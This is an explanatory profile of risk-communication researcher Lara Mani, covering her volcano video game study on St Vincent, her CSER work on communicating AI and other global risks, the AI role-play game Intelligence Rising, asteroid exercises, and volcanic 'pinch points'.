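# Lara Mani on Communicating Global Catastrophic Risk to the Public

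## From geological hazards to a volcano video game, 2013–2018

Lara Mani is a volcanologist and a researcher in risk communication, the exchange of information about a danger with the people who may be affected by it or must make decisions about it. She works at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Her university staff profile, *Dr Lara Mani*, listed her as an Assistant Research Professor in May 2026; she was previously a Senior Research Associate there. CSER studies existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects, and the wider class of global catastrophic risks, which could seriously harm people across the whole world. In all her work since her doctorate, Mani has asked what evidence shows that a given way of communicating a risk works.

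In an interview, CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2020), Mani describes taking a first degree in geological hazards at Portsmouth, working as a geotechnical engineer on redevelopment projects around the UK, and taking a master's in volcanology at Clermont-Ferrand in France. In 2013 she began a doctorate at Plymouth, where she noticed that people working to reduce disaster risk regularly used creative media, with very little evidence that it helped. For her project, she built a video game about a Caribbean volcano and tested it. Mani, Cole and Stewart (2016) published preliminary results in *Using video games for volcanic hazard education and communication*, in the journal *Natural Hazards and Earth System Sciences*. Her doctoral thesis, *Using Computer Visualisations to Educate and Communicate Volcanic Hazards to At-Risk Communities* (Mani, 2018), gives the full account.

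### A volcano that most residents had never seen erupt

La Soufrière fills the north of St Vincent, an island of about 110,000 people in the eastern Caribbean. It erupted explosively in 1718, 1812, 1902 and 1979. The 1902 eruption killed more than 1,500 people. The one in 1979 was much smaller and killed nobody, but it sent between 15,000 and 20,000 people into shelters, some for up to four months. By the time of Mani's fieldwork more than half the population was too young to remember it, and hurricanes, floods and landslides came often enough to take up most of the attention that people had for preparing. (The volcano erupted again in 2020–21, after the study had ended.)

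Islanders knew they had a volcano, and families handed down stories of the 1979 eruption, but people lacked a grasp of what the volcano does and which places it reaches. Many called both ash and mudflows "lava". Of the people Crosweller surveyed in 2009, only 29% had seen the official hazard map, although it appeared in the telephone directory. In a survey by Armijos and Few that Mani cites, 93% of respondents in the most exposed communities said they knew where to go in an eruption, yet 92% had no emergency plan of their own.

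Outreach workers in many countries had already tried puppet films, comic strips, board games and serious games on problems of this kind. Serious games are built mainly to teach, train or explore a problem. One of the first was the United Nations' *Stop Disasters!*, in which players fortify a town against floods, earthquakes and other hazards. Mani found no study of whether the game or the puppet films taught people anything.

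She had some reason to think a game might help. On Montserrat, another volcanic island, Haynes and colleagues had found that residents understood the link between terrain and hazard much better from aerial photographs than from a flat contour map, and were slightly better at locating themselves with a 3D map. A game could go further and let people move around their own island. But after an education programme in Auckland, New Zealand, 28% of residents wanted to prepare less. Paton and colleagues, who reported this, thought that learning about volcano monitoring had made people feel safer.

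### Building *St. Vincent's Volcano*

Mani started by asking future users what they wanted. In August 2014 a researcher from STREVA, a project on resilience in volcanic areas, put her questions to 18 residents in two focus groups, in Owia and Petit Bordel, both inside the highest hazard zone. Mani also emailed a questionnaire to six agencies and organisations involved in volcano education. The one person who replied helped run outreach across the English-speaking eastern Caribbean and knew the other agencies well, so the answers were worth taking seriously. But the 2016 paper by Mani and colleagues refers to questionnaires in the plural, which makes the consultation look more extensive than it was.

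The agency respondent wanted a game that took 15 to 30 minutes to play, worked offline, and included the existing hazard map. Residents wanted it to show the 1979 eruption and what it had done to communities. Both named schoolchildren as the main audience, which suited a video game because the government gave every secondary student a laptop. A participant in Owia asked for something simple enough for older people who were uneasy with computers. Another, in Petit Bordel, warned that some people would feel the game was "mocking" them unless the team explained its purpose.

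Mani then collected plume heights, wind directions and the order of events in 1902 and 1979 from scientific papers and witness accounts, and drew 13 storyboards. For the teaching she relied on Kolb's theory of experiential learning, in which a person has an experience, reflects on it, draws a general idea from it and tries the idea out. The order of play follows that cycle:

- The player explores a 3D model of the island, made from elevation data and satellite images, and can lay the hazard map over it to find the zone in which a town lies.
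- The player watches the 1902 or 1979 eruption from one of three towns near the volcano, with captions and mock radio bulletins.
- Three further scenes isolate the hazards: explosions and ash fall, pyroclastic flows (fast, hot avalanches of gas, ash and rock) and lahars (volcanic mudflows). In each, the player finds five numbered icons that open short explanations.
- A quiz of six multiple-choice questions follows, with an immediate correction after each wrong answer and a medal at the end.

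A team at Plymouth built the game between September 2014 and March 2015. Richard Robertson, director of the University of the West Indies Seismic Research Centre, which monitors the volcano, commented on an unfinished version and recorded the radio voices. Nine Plymouth undergraduates then tried the game. They liked the content but got lost navigating it. Mani added instructions and fixed the sound and graphics, but had no time to test the new version before she left for St Vincent.

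She meant the game to support existing sessions. Each April, around the anniversary of the 1979 eruption, the island holds a Volcano Awareness Week, when staff from the Seismic Research Centre and the national emergency agency visit schools. Ideally, they would give their usual talk and then use the game.

### What the quizzes recorded

Mani mainly used pre- and post-tests, in which people answer the same questions before and after an activity, to measure what changed. Her test had 12 mostly open-ended questions, such as what a pyroclastic flow is or how long after an eruption lahars can occur. She reworded and reordered the questions for the second test so that people could not simply repeat a memorised answer. She marked each test anonymously out of 54, with extra marks for detail.

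Between March and May 2015 she visited 13 secondary schools and collected data from 126 students at six of them. The students were all 14 or 15 and had already covered volcanoes in geography. She excluded 31 incomplete sets of data and 22 in which students had cheated, often by copying verbatim from the internet. That left 73 students, of whom 65 had played the game and eight had only heard the talk. She also ran sessions without the talk for 25 adults in four towns, and kept 23 sets of data.

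Take the 65 students who played. Their average score rose from 11.7% to 20.0%, a gain of 8.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 9.7), or about four and a half marks out of 54. Someone who starts high has less room to improve, so Mani also used a normalised gain devised by Hake, which divides the improvement by the improvement still possible:

(20.0 − 11.7) ÷ (100 − 11.7) ≈ 0.09

On average, the students gained about 9% of the marks they had been missing. The adults' scores rose from 16.0% to 25.3%, a normalised gain of 0.11. These increases are small but statistically significant. After playing, the average student still missed four out of five marks, partly because the marking scheme rewarded fine detail.

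The 8.3 points, which Mani and colleagues gave as the students' result in 2016, also mix people who only played with people who heard the talk too. In her thesis Mani separates them:

| Session | Students | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk only | 8 | 6.9 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Game only | 19 | 8.5 | 13.9 | 5.5 |
| Talk and game, same session | 20 | 7.8 | 18.0 | 10.2 |
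| Talk, then game a week later | 26 | 16.8 | 25.9 | 9.1 |

Students who heard only an ordinary talk gained about twice as much as those who only played the game, the reverse of what Mani had expected. Those who had both in one session gained no more than those who had only the talk. The talk-only group also improved most on the three marks for the hazard map, so there is no sign that the 3D version did better than a presenter with a slide.

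The students in the last row of the table, however, took their first quiz a week after the talk, just before they played, because the earlier classes had been too large for data collection. Mani treats the late baseline as a possible bias. But it means their 9.1 points measure what the game session added to the talk, which is the best evidence in the thesis for using the game as a supplement. The week's interval may have helped, or those two schools may just have been different. Mani could not assign students at random because she had to fit each session to the school's timetable, class size and equipment. In her statistical comparison of normalised gains, the only reliable difference was between this group and the game-only group. Eight students from one school are too few to show that a talk works better than a game.

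In January 2016 Mani ran the talk and the game with 59 students of similar age in Plymouth, who gained 4.9 points. Some questions, such as the name of the volcano, favoured islanders, so she removed them and recalculated. The St Vincent students still gained more, 6.6 points compared with 4.0, and Mani concludes that people who live with a hazard learn more from outreach about it. She may be right, but the evidence is weak. The gap is small compared with the variation within each group, the Plymouth classes were unruly enough for teachers to step in, and the normalised gain of 0.12 she reports for the St Vincent students looks too high, since her own averages imply about 0.07.

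She also returned to two of the St Vincent schools in April 2016 and gave 37 students the quiz again, but had to discard 28 of the results because of cheating. Most of the remaining nine students had lost some of their gains but still scored higher than they had at the start, and their teachers confirmed that they had had no volcano lessons in between. All nine had both heard the talk and played the game, so the lasting effects of the two can't be separated.

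### Engagement, memory and behaviour

Mani filmed the student sessions and coded the behaviour of 12 students every 15 seconds. The two who only heard the talk were on task throughout, but spent 92% of the time sitting and listening. The ten who played the game were on task for about 81% of the time, and far more of that time was active. Education researchers generally expect active engagement to bring more learning, but here it was associated with less. Mani attributes this to the presenters, Omari Graham and Clevon Ash of the Seismic Research Centre, whom she describes as animated and entertaining, though she admits that this is anecdotal. Her coding also counted using the computer for the task as active and listening as passive, so a game session was bound to look more active whatever the students took in.

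Mani saw the game prompt adults to share memories of the 1979 eruption, an effect the quizzes could not show. In Fancy, a town close to the volcano, one player saw the animated pyroclastic flow and began to describe the heat and noise of the "thunder cloud" that came down the mountain that year. Others joined in with memories of raising the alarm and leaving home. Mani came to think that the game might work best with adults as a way to start such conversations, a reasonable idea that she did not test. She also drew the ethical lesson that anyone who shows people a realistic eruption of their own volcano should have a plan for those who find it distressing.

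The adults' scores also need careful interpretation. Community leaders recruited the adults for weekday sessions, 83% were women, and about half had degrees. The game's software recorded quiz answers from 18 of them. They got 60% of the questions right, but eight of the eleven asked what volcanic ash is chose a wrong answer, minutes after the game had covered it. Such data are useful mainly for finding which explanations to rewrite.

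The study supports a modest claim about learning. About nine in ten participants on St Vincent scored higher straight after a session that included the game than they had before it. No group took both quizzes without teaching in between, so some of the rise may come from practice. The study provides no evidence about behaviour. Mani says she could not establish whether better knowledge led anyone to prepare, and the Auckland result makes it rash to assume that it did.

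Mani and colleagues recommend that others who build such games use handwritten quizzes under exam conditions and a testing plan that works with a class of over 100 or in a room without electricity. They warn that a game takes longer and costs more to produce than conventional outreach materials; theirs took developers much of a year. In her thesis, Mani adds that a single session is probably not enough, and compares hazard education to first-aid training, which people repeat every few years because they forget it.

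After her doctorate she returned to industry for a time, unsure where an interdisciplinary researcher belonged. She joined CSER in early 2020. By that November, she told CSER, she was evaluating another game, *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise about the future of AI.

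## Communicating AI and other global risks at CSER, from 2020

CSER hired Mani for A Science of Global Risk, a project funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation. The *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* (2020) lists two tasks for her: building an evidence base for ways of presenting global risk, and finding out how better knowledge of it leads to action, a question her doctorate had left open.

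In November 2020, Mani told CSER that the "essential first step" was to learn how well people understand global catastrophic risks, how they feel about them, and whether they believe such events could affect their daily lives. That would show which messages and tools were worth trying. She already had one tool to study, the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising*. She wanted to know how well it drew people into conversations about AI safety and ethics, and whether it affected their decisions.

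### Public perceptions

Mani does not appear to have published any research on that first step. The selected publications on her CSER profile, *Lara Mani*, cover eruptions, an asteroid exercise and crisis communication on St Vincent. They include no study of what the public thinks about global risks, and she does not seem to have published one elsewhere. CSER did take the subject seriously enough to host Georgiana Gilgallon, communications director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. She came as a visiting researcher to work closely with Mani, according to CSER's *Georgiana Gilgallon*.

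Other researchers have started to fill the gap. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed about 1,500 adults in Great Britain online between 31 July and 2 August 2024 for *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024). Its researchers distinguish between asking people to name threats unprompted and asking them to rate threats from a list. The first method shows what is already on people's minds, and the second shows how they judge a danger once reminded of it. Communicators need both, because a risk that people rate as serious but never think of needs a different campaign from one they have considered and dismissed. Rethink Priorities concluded that AI was not a wholly niche worry, but that it concerned the British public much less than nuclear weapons or climate change. These results are a poor guide to opinion on AI more than two years later.

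The wider literature is still small. Oregon Research Institute's *The End of the World*, a project that began in May 2025, is intended to be the first systematic study of how the public responds to global catastrophic risks and human extinction. For example, its researchers plan to ask how much action people think these dangers deserve when the same money could go towards basic needs. They also allow that some people may be indifferent to extinction, or even welcome it. If many people feel this way, a message that relies on dread of extinction won't work on part of its audience.

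### What Mani has said about motivation

Mani has explained in interviews what she thinks moves people. In October 2020 she spoke with Coleman Snell for 83 minutes on the 21st Talks podcast episode *Communicating Existential Threats with Dr. Lara Mani* (2020). They discussed how to communicate global risks to the public, politicians and business people, using AI, climate change and volcanic eruptions as examples.

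The clearest record of her opinions dates from June 2023, when she appeared with Martin Rees, the astronomer who co-founded CSER, and Paul Ingram, who works there on nuclear war, on Stories of Impact (2023). The Templeton World Charity Foundation makes this podcast about research it funds, so it was a friendly setting. Its written summary, *Existential Risk with Lord Martin Rees* (2023), attributes several views to Mani:

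- On climate change, she thinks many people do not feel the consequences, see the problem as distant, and so are hard to move to concern or action.
- On risk in general, she says that people need to shift from extrinsic to intrinsic motivation, that is, from outside pressure or reward to reasons of their own. The first step is to build awareness, especially in government and policy.
- She is "pretty hopeful". The COVID-19 pandemic and the war in Ukraine put extreme risks on the agenda, and she believes the public is getting better at understanding them.

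None of these remarks is about AI. Ingram spoke about deepfakes and the speed of AI development, and Rees warned against handing important decisions to systems that nobody fully understands. Mani's point about distance concerns climate. It may be reasonable to extend it to AI, but she does not do so there.

She had made a similar point about climate in 2020, when she told CSER that people struggle to grasp the effects of their actions when those effects are on the other side of the world or invisible in the oceans and atmosphere. She also argued that societies would have to confront poverty and inequality before they could deal with the climate crisis, which implies that better communication would not be enough by itself.

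Mani is an experienced communicator, but she had not tested these judgements. To show that public understanding is improving, for instance, someone would have to ask comparable people the same questions over several years. Her emphasis on awareness is also hard to reconcile with a finding in her own thesis, that some Auckland residents wanted to prepare less after learning about their volcanoes. Awareness may lead to action more directly among officials, who can fund a warning system whatever the public feels about it, but this is also untested.

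### Tests of messages about AI

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, studied how effective it was to warn the American and Dutch public that AI could cause human extinction. Mani helped review a post summarising the work but is not an author of it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used the same basic method as Mani's doctorate, a pre- and post-test. The researchers asked people at a March 2026 Harvard talk and discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* how likely it was that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

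A rise of 20 points in one evening is large, and it counts against the idea that extinction is too remote to think about. But these people had chosen to attend, and half of them already put the risk at 50% or more. There was no comparison group, Soares co-wrote the book, and a survey at the end of an event cannot show whether the change lasted.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich used a much larger sample and a stronger design. *Existential Risk Narratives About Artificial Intelligence Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025) reports their experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. Because participants were assigned at random, differences between the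 groups can be attributed to the headlines.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the common complaint that talk of distant catastrophe draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. They found that catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but left them just as alert to present harms, which worried them more throughout. Gilardi concludes that public discussion should not be "either-or".

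*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which the Centre for Future Generations wrote with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, takes a harder line against extinction messages. In its summary, the Centre argues that communication centred on existential risk has not produced sustained mobilisation, and gives three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth and so misjudge how quickly AI could advance, and they cannot connect extinction with their own lives. Mani makes a point similar to the third about climate change. The Centre proposes talking about jobs, relationships and mental health, since public concern about AI rises when people hear about harms close to home.

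The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Hoes and Gilardi show that warnings about extinction do not reduce other worries, which removes one objection to using them. They do not show that such warnings make anyone write to a politician or join a campaign. They also find that people worry more about present harms, which gives some support to the advice to start with those harms.

The case for emphasising concrete harms is weakest in its later steps. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* relies on everyday worries making AI a bigger political issue, which would create demand for structural measures against its risks in general. That could happen, but voters who are worried about their jobs may ask for retraining and redundancy pay, and be satisfied with those, without supporting limits on the most dangerous systems. To settle the question, researchers would need to give different groups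 different messages and record which policies they support and what they do about it. Mani set out to collect this kind of evidence in 2020, but for AI it is still mostly missing.

### *Intelligence Rising*

Most of Mani's own work on AI concerns a single game, *Intelligence Rising*. Shahar Avin, a CSER researcher, had the idea for it after visiting Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017, where he took part in a three-person role play about the future of AI. The game had been running for about two years when Mani arrived. In the spring of 2020 the team began to build an online version, and *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, lists her among the contributors to that version. She is not an author of either of the main papers about the game.

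CSER's *Intelligence Rising* describes a session for four to twelve players that lasts about four hours. Players play political leaders and their AI advisers, or chief executives and their teams at technology companies. Each turn represents two years, and a game usually covers ten to fourteen years in five to seven turns. The scenario typically runs until someone develops "radically transformative" AI, meaning AI that could change most of life and society in ways that are practically irreversible.

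Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, set out the rules of an early version for eight players, who ran the American and Chinese governments and the companies Alphabet and Tencent. A turn went like this:

1. The players negotiate with one another.
2. They choose their actions, some public and some hidden from the other teams. Each organisation has a limited supply of AI "talent", which it assigns to research or to products.
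3. The players roll one die for each unit of talent on a project to see whether it succeeds. Research follows a tree of technologies, in which earlier advances unlock later ones.
4. The facilitator decides the results of other actions and announces the new state of the world.

A separate "world chaos" score rises with side effects, such as governments neglecting climate change because AI has distracted them. Afterwards, the facilitator reveals what was hidden, and the players discuss what surprised them and which outcomes they found unconvincing.

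Avin and colleagues wanted unlikely events to happen in the game about as often as they do in real life, so they advised players that roughly one action in ten should be something they thought their character had only a 10% chance of doing. In one game played in Cambridge, the story ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a mostly contented public living on a universal basic income, and reports that someone had built human-level AI. Estimates of the chance that the AI was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

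Some evidence suggests that role play helps people foresee events. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked people to predict decisions in real conflicts. Both experts and novices did badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Groups who acted out the roles and dealt with one another predicted the actual decisions much more accurately. This supports using role play to explore possible futures, but it does not show whether players leave with different views or act differently at work.

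The early results for the game itself are also limited. After more than 30 events with three to 70 participants each, Avin and colleagues reported that players seemed satisfied, most were interested in playing again, and many wanted to read more. Mani's doctoral research is a reason for caution about these results, because the St Vincent students who participated most actively had not learned the most.

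By 2024 the team could draw on 43 games. For *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, an elicitation expert asked the three senior facilitators structured questions about what they had seen. They described races between developers that made the simulated world less stable, and international agreements that players reached but then struggled to maintain. They also thought the game was good at showing participants how uncertain and complicated AI governance is.

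Facilitators who have watched this many games are well placed to describe how people play, but not to judge whether the game changed anyone's real decisions. A civil servant who signs a treaty while playing the president of China is doing what she thinks that president would do, under rules the designers wrote. The facilitators do not know what she would have done at work without the game, and they did not see what she did there a year later. They were also recalling sessions they had run themselves, so they were probably inclined to think the effort was worthwhile.

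CSER has a more suitable plan for evaluating the game, which combines surveys of participants before and after play with observation during the game and an assessment by the facilitator. CSER announced that academic publications would follow "shortly", and *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* cites a forthcoming evaluation by Mani and others that uses surveys and interviews. No published version seems to exist. Even a good result from those surveys would mainly concern attitudes. Answering the question Mani raised in 2020 about decisions would require a later follow-up, preferably with a comparison group.

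Mani has used scenario exercises for biosecurity as well as AI, according to her profile at Lucy Cavendish College, Cambridge. She also co-wrote a chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk* on ParEvo, a method for groups to explore alternative futures together.

### Asteroid exercises and a review for the United Nations

The field of planetary defence, which prepares for asteroid and comet impacts, has used scenario exercises for years. Mani and nine others co-wrote *When It Strikes, Are We Ready?* (Ravan and colleagues, 2022), on the lessons of an exercise at the 7th Planetary Defense Conference in 2021. Over four days, disaster managers responded to a fictional asteroid due to hit Europe at short notice. The concern about communication was that Europe has shared emergency systems to draw on, but it was less clear how other regions would obtain information about an impact or cope with one.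 Ravan and colleagues also called for asteroid specialists and disaster responders to stay in regular contact. These lessons came from a discussion among professionals, and the exercise did not compare warnings to see which worked best.

Exercises like this may still have had more practical effect than anything yet recorded for *Intelligence Rising*. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a review for policy readers by Mani and her CSER colleague Lalitha Sundaram, describes how regular exercises exposed a need for better international coordination. After recommendations from a UN committee in 2013, governments and space agencies set up one network to track dangerous objects and share warnings, and another to plan space missions against them. Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in late December 2024 and by late January 2025 estimated its chance of hitting Earth at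 over 1%. That set off the warning procedure, and the first network shared information with governments and organised more observations until they ruled out an impact. Many participants in these exercises were practising their own jobs, which probably makes it easier to turn lessons into procedures.

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council commissioned the review as a basic introduction to the subject. It is the closest Mani has come to acting on her view that awareness should begin with policymakers. She and Sundaram start with definitions. They use "global catastrophic risk" more strictly than its general sense of serious worldwide harm, to mean the risk of an event that could kill at least 10% of the world's population or alter humanity's course, but from which civilisation could recover. COVID-19, with 7 to 20 million deaths, falls far short, and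 so does the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed at most 5.4% of people then alive. They admit that the 10% figure is arbitrary. They are also inconsistent about whether existential risks are the most extreme global catastrophic risks or a separate and worse class, which could confuse the newcomers they are writing for.

Sundaram and Mani are wary of headline probabilities. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century, with AI the largest contributor at about one in ten. Sundaram and Mani object that numbers like these are subjective and leave out how a disaster would unfold, and that a low guess can lead governments to neglect a hazard. They use volcanic eruptions as an example. Ord puts this risk at 1 in 10,000, but Mani and her colleague Mike Cassidy put the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption this century at one in six.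 The comparison is unfair to Ord, because he was estimating the chance that eruptions destroy humanity's prospects, while Mani and Cassidy were estimating how often very large eruptions happen. Readers who see the two figures together could easily think he was wrong by a factor of more than a thousand.

Sundaram and Mani prefer to explain how a hazard leads to a catastrophe. They use an asteroid example from Avin and colleagues (2018), who divide the process into three parts: nobody is able to deflect the asteroid, dust from the impact spreads round the world, and the loss of sunlight disrupts food production. This explanation shows officials several places to intervene, and some of the same measures would help after a nuclear war or a huge eruption. Mani used similar reasoning for her "pinch points", places where vital infrastructure clusters near active volcanoes. Sundaram and Mani also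 argue that preparing for the worst cases builds resilience to smaller and more frequent disasters, which should appeal to a finance ministry. Their approach is a sensible way to present these risks to officials, though they offer no evidence that officials find it more persuasive than a probability.

Knowing whom to persuade is a harder problem. Governments and international bodies mostly manage these dangers one hazard at a time, and Sundaram and Mani think it almost impossible to say with certainty who would be responsible for a global catastrophe. Their detailed examples are biological threats and nuclear weapons, which at least have treaties and agencies. The gap they single out is advanced technology such as AI.

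## Volcanic eruptions as a neglected global risk, from 2021

Researchers who studied volcanoes as a global risk long concentrated on the largest eruptions. The Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI) ranks eruptions from 0 to 8, and most steps mean about ten times more erupted material. A VEI 8 eruption, often called a supereruption, throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, an article on extreme risks, is typical of this older focus. It treats a magnitude 7 eruption as a likely global catastrophe, because it would cool the climate and disrupt food production, and a magnitude 8 as a possible end to civilisation.

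According to Eos' *The Understudied Risks of Low-Magnitude Eruptions* (2021), Mani was tired of hearing about the Yellowstone supervolcano. She thought a catastrophe there was plausible, but that volcanoes could also cause worldwide harm in other ways. She was puzzled by Iceland's Eyjafjallajökull, whose 2010 eruption grounded more than 100,000 flights although it reached only VEI 4.

### Seven pinch points

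Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021) argued in *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions*, a short comment in *Nature Communications*, that an eruption's location can matter as much as its size. They called the usual assumption that larger eruptions are more likely to cause a global catastrophe "VEI-GCR symmetry" (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk). The assumption fits Tambora, a VEI 7 eruption in Indonesia in 1815, which put so much sulphur into the stratosphere that frosts spread across the northern hemisphere and crops failed in Europe. But shipping lanes, submarine cables, flight routes and factories now cluster in a few places, some of them near volcanoes capable of VEI 3 to 6 eruptions.

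Mani and colleagues' main evidence is a comparison of two eruptions. Pinatubo, in the Philippines, erupted in 1991 at VEI 6, about 100 times the scale of Eyjafjallajökull, and cost about $374 million, or $740 million in 2021 prices. Eyjafjallajökull cost the world economy about $5 billion because the wind carried its ash towards Europe and authorities closed the airspace. The researchers call it the most expensive eruption on record.

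They then looked for other places with the same kind of exposure, starting with shipping choke points, and found seven "pinch points". The details below are from 2021.

| Pinch point | Volcanoes | What an eruption could disrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Tatun group, on the edge of Taipei | The port of Taipei and the power supply of TSMC, maker of over 90% of the most advanced chips |
| China–North Korea border | Mount Paektu | Flights from Seoul to Osaka and Tokyo; shipping in the Sea of Japan |
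| Luzon Strait | Pinatubo, Taal, Mayon and others | At least 17 submarine cables; a major shipping route |
| Strait of Malacca | Sinabung, Toba, Merapi | A route for 40% of global trade; flights around Singapore and Kuala Lumpur |
| Mediterranean | Santorini, Vesuvius, Campi Flegrei | Cables, ports, the Suez Canal and European airspace |
| North Atlantic | Katla, Hekla, Grímsvötn | Flights between London and New York |
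| Pacific Northwest | Rainier, Baker, Glacier Peak | Seattle's seaports and airports |

### From a severed cable to a catastrophe

In the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, the cascade would begin with an eruption, perhaps from a submarine volcano, that caused an underwater landslide or a tsunami. This would break some of the cables linking China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. Internet traffic would slow or stop, banks and exchanges would struggle to trade, and the disruption would spread to financial markets elsewhere. Ships might also have to avoid the strait.

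The steps that follow the landslide have happened before. In 2006, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Taiwan caused undersea landslides that cut nine cables. Hong Kong lost up to 80% of its communication capacity, financial markets were disrupted for weeks, and 11 ships took 49 days to repair the damage. This makes the later steps credible, but the trigger was an earthquake, and Mani and colleagues give no example of an eruption doing the same in the strait. The outage also didn't lead to anything most people would call a global catastrophe.

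Whether a moderate eruption that severely disrupts trade counts as a global catastrophe depends on the definition. In 2021 Mani and colleagues used a broad definition, worldwide harm, which a severe shock to trade could meet. Such a shock would fall far short of the threshold Sundaram and Mani adopted in 2025, the death of a tenth of humanity or a change in humanity's course. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* describes a literature with an even stricter standard, in which a catastrophe affects all of humanity and its results are permanent. Eyjafjallajökull killed nobody and cost less than 0.01% of that year's world output. It is good evidence that a moderate eruption can disrupt several continents, but it does little to show that one can cause a catastrophe under either of the stricter definitions.

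A pinch-point eruption would have to trigger something else, such as a famine or a war, to kill on that scale. The University of Cambridge press release briefly describes one way this could happen, with ruined harvests leading to food shortages and then political turmoil. Mani and colleagues do not estimate how large the eruption or how long the outage would have to be.

Mani and colleagues give no probabilities for any of the seven places, but they quote two estimates from a 2018 report by the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, which modelled five-year losses in world output of $2.51 trillion from an eruption of Merapi and $7.63 trillion from one of Rainier. Both scenarios are VEI 6, the top of the range, with about a thousand times the material of a VEI 3. The Rainier figure is about 1,500 times what Eyjafjallajökull cost, and they do not explain why closing airspace over the northern United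 States and parts of Canada should be so much more expensive than closing Europe's. Even so, it is roughly 2% of world output over five years, a serious loss from which the world would recover.

The missing probabilities matter because Mani told the press that moderate eruptions were "the more likely risks". Moderate eruptions are certainly more common than giant ones, but the chance of a catastrophe also depends on whether the eruption disables nearby infrastructure and whether that failure spreads far enough. Nobody can say which danger is greater without estimating how often each kind of eruption happens and how often it leads to catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eruptions at pinch points were 50 times as common as VEI 7 eruptions, but that only one in 1,000 led to catastrophe, compared with one in ten VEI 7 eruptions. The VEI 7 eruptions would still cause twice as many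 catastrophes.

The seven places also differ in how likely an eruption is. Iceland's volcanoes erupt often. Taiwan's Tatun group was mainly active between 2.8 million and 200,000 years ago, though frequent small earthquakes suggest it is not extinct. An eruption there could have enormous consequences for chip supply, but a government deciding where to spend money also needs to know how likely one is.

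Other specialists have accepted part of the argument. Chris Newhall of the Earth Observatory of Singapore told Eos that most of the vulnerability arose in the late 20th and 21st centuries. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of how regions would withstand global catastrophes, still treats the direct effects of ash and volcanic flows as a worldwide concern mainly at VEI 7 and 8, but it gives equal weight to the volcano's location. *Analyzing Volcanic Impacts of Low-VEI Eruptions at Global Pinch Points* (2025), a conference abstract with preliminary results, suggests that in a warmer climate smaller eruptions will put less material into the stratosphere. They would cool the planet less and leave more pollution lower in the atmosphere, where it can damage crops and water.

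Mani and colleagues' recommendations are easier to defend than the claim about likelihood. They want specialists in geology, engineering and economics to map how systems depend on one another and to draw event trees, diagrams that trace each failure to the next. This work could show where a spare cable route or a second supplier would help, and many of these measures would also be useful after an earthquake or a storm. *Global Catastrophic Risk From Low Magnitude Volcanic Eruptions* (Mani, Tzachor and Cole, 2024), a reprint of the article in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, still includes no probabilities.

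### "Minor" eruptions in the headlines

Two headlines about the article overstated its evidence, but the exaggeration began with Mani's own quotation. In the University of Cambridge press release, she said that "even a minor eruption" in one of the seven areas could disrupt supply chains and financial systems. The article mostly uses "lower-magnitude" or "moderate", and the eruptions it covers include Pinatubo, one of the largest of the 20th century. Journalists followed Mani's simpler wording in VICE's "Even Minor Volcanic Eruptions Could Cause Global Catastrophe, Study Finds" and WIRED's "Even Small Volcanic Eruptions Could Create Global Chaos".

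On CSER's website, Mani says that people should stop thinking in terms of colossal eruptions destroying the world, then concedes that this worry is "valid" before calling smaller eruptions more probable. The university's version of the quotation leaves out this useful concession and adds a reference to Hollywood films. Gizmodo used the university's version in *We're Worried About the Wrong Volcanoes*, a headline which implies that the largest volcanoes can be dismissed, though Mani did not go quite that far.

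The journalists introduced some errors themselves. Gizmodo gave the Rainier loss as $7.63 billion instead of trillion, and VICE reported that Hong Kong took 49 days to restore power, when the 49 days refer to cable repairs. Both articles still explain the central idea that the danger lies in where infrastructure is located, and VICE quotes Mani's point that humanity "prioritizes efficiency over resilience". The coverage shows that the idea was easy to report, but not what readers learned from it, which is the kind of evidence Mani had collected on St Vincent.

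### The case for preparing for huge eruptions

On 15 January 2022 the undersea volcano Hunga Tonga–Hunga Haʻapai sent gas and ash 58 kilometres into the air and set off tsunamis nearly 20 metres high. It was the largest atmospheric explosion that instruments have ever recorded, but it lasted only 11 hours and killed four people. Mani called it "the volcanic equivalent of an asteroid just missing the Earth".

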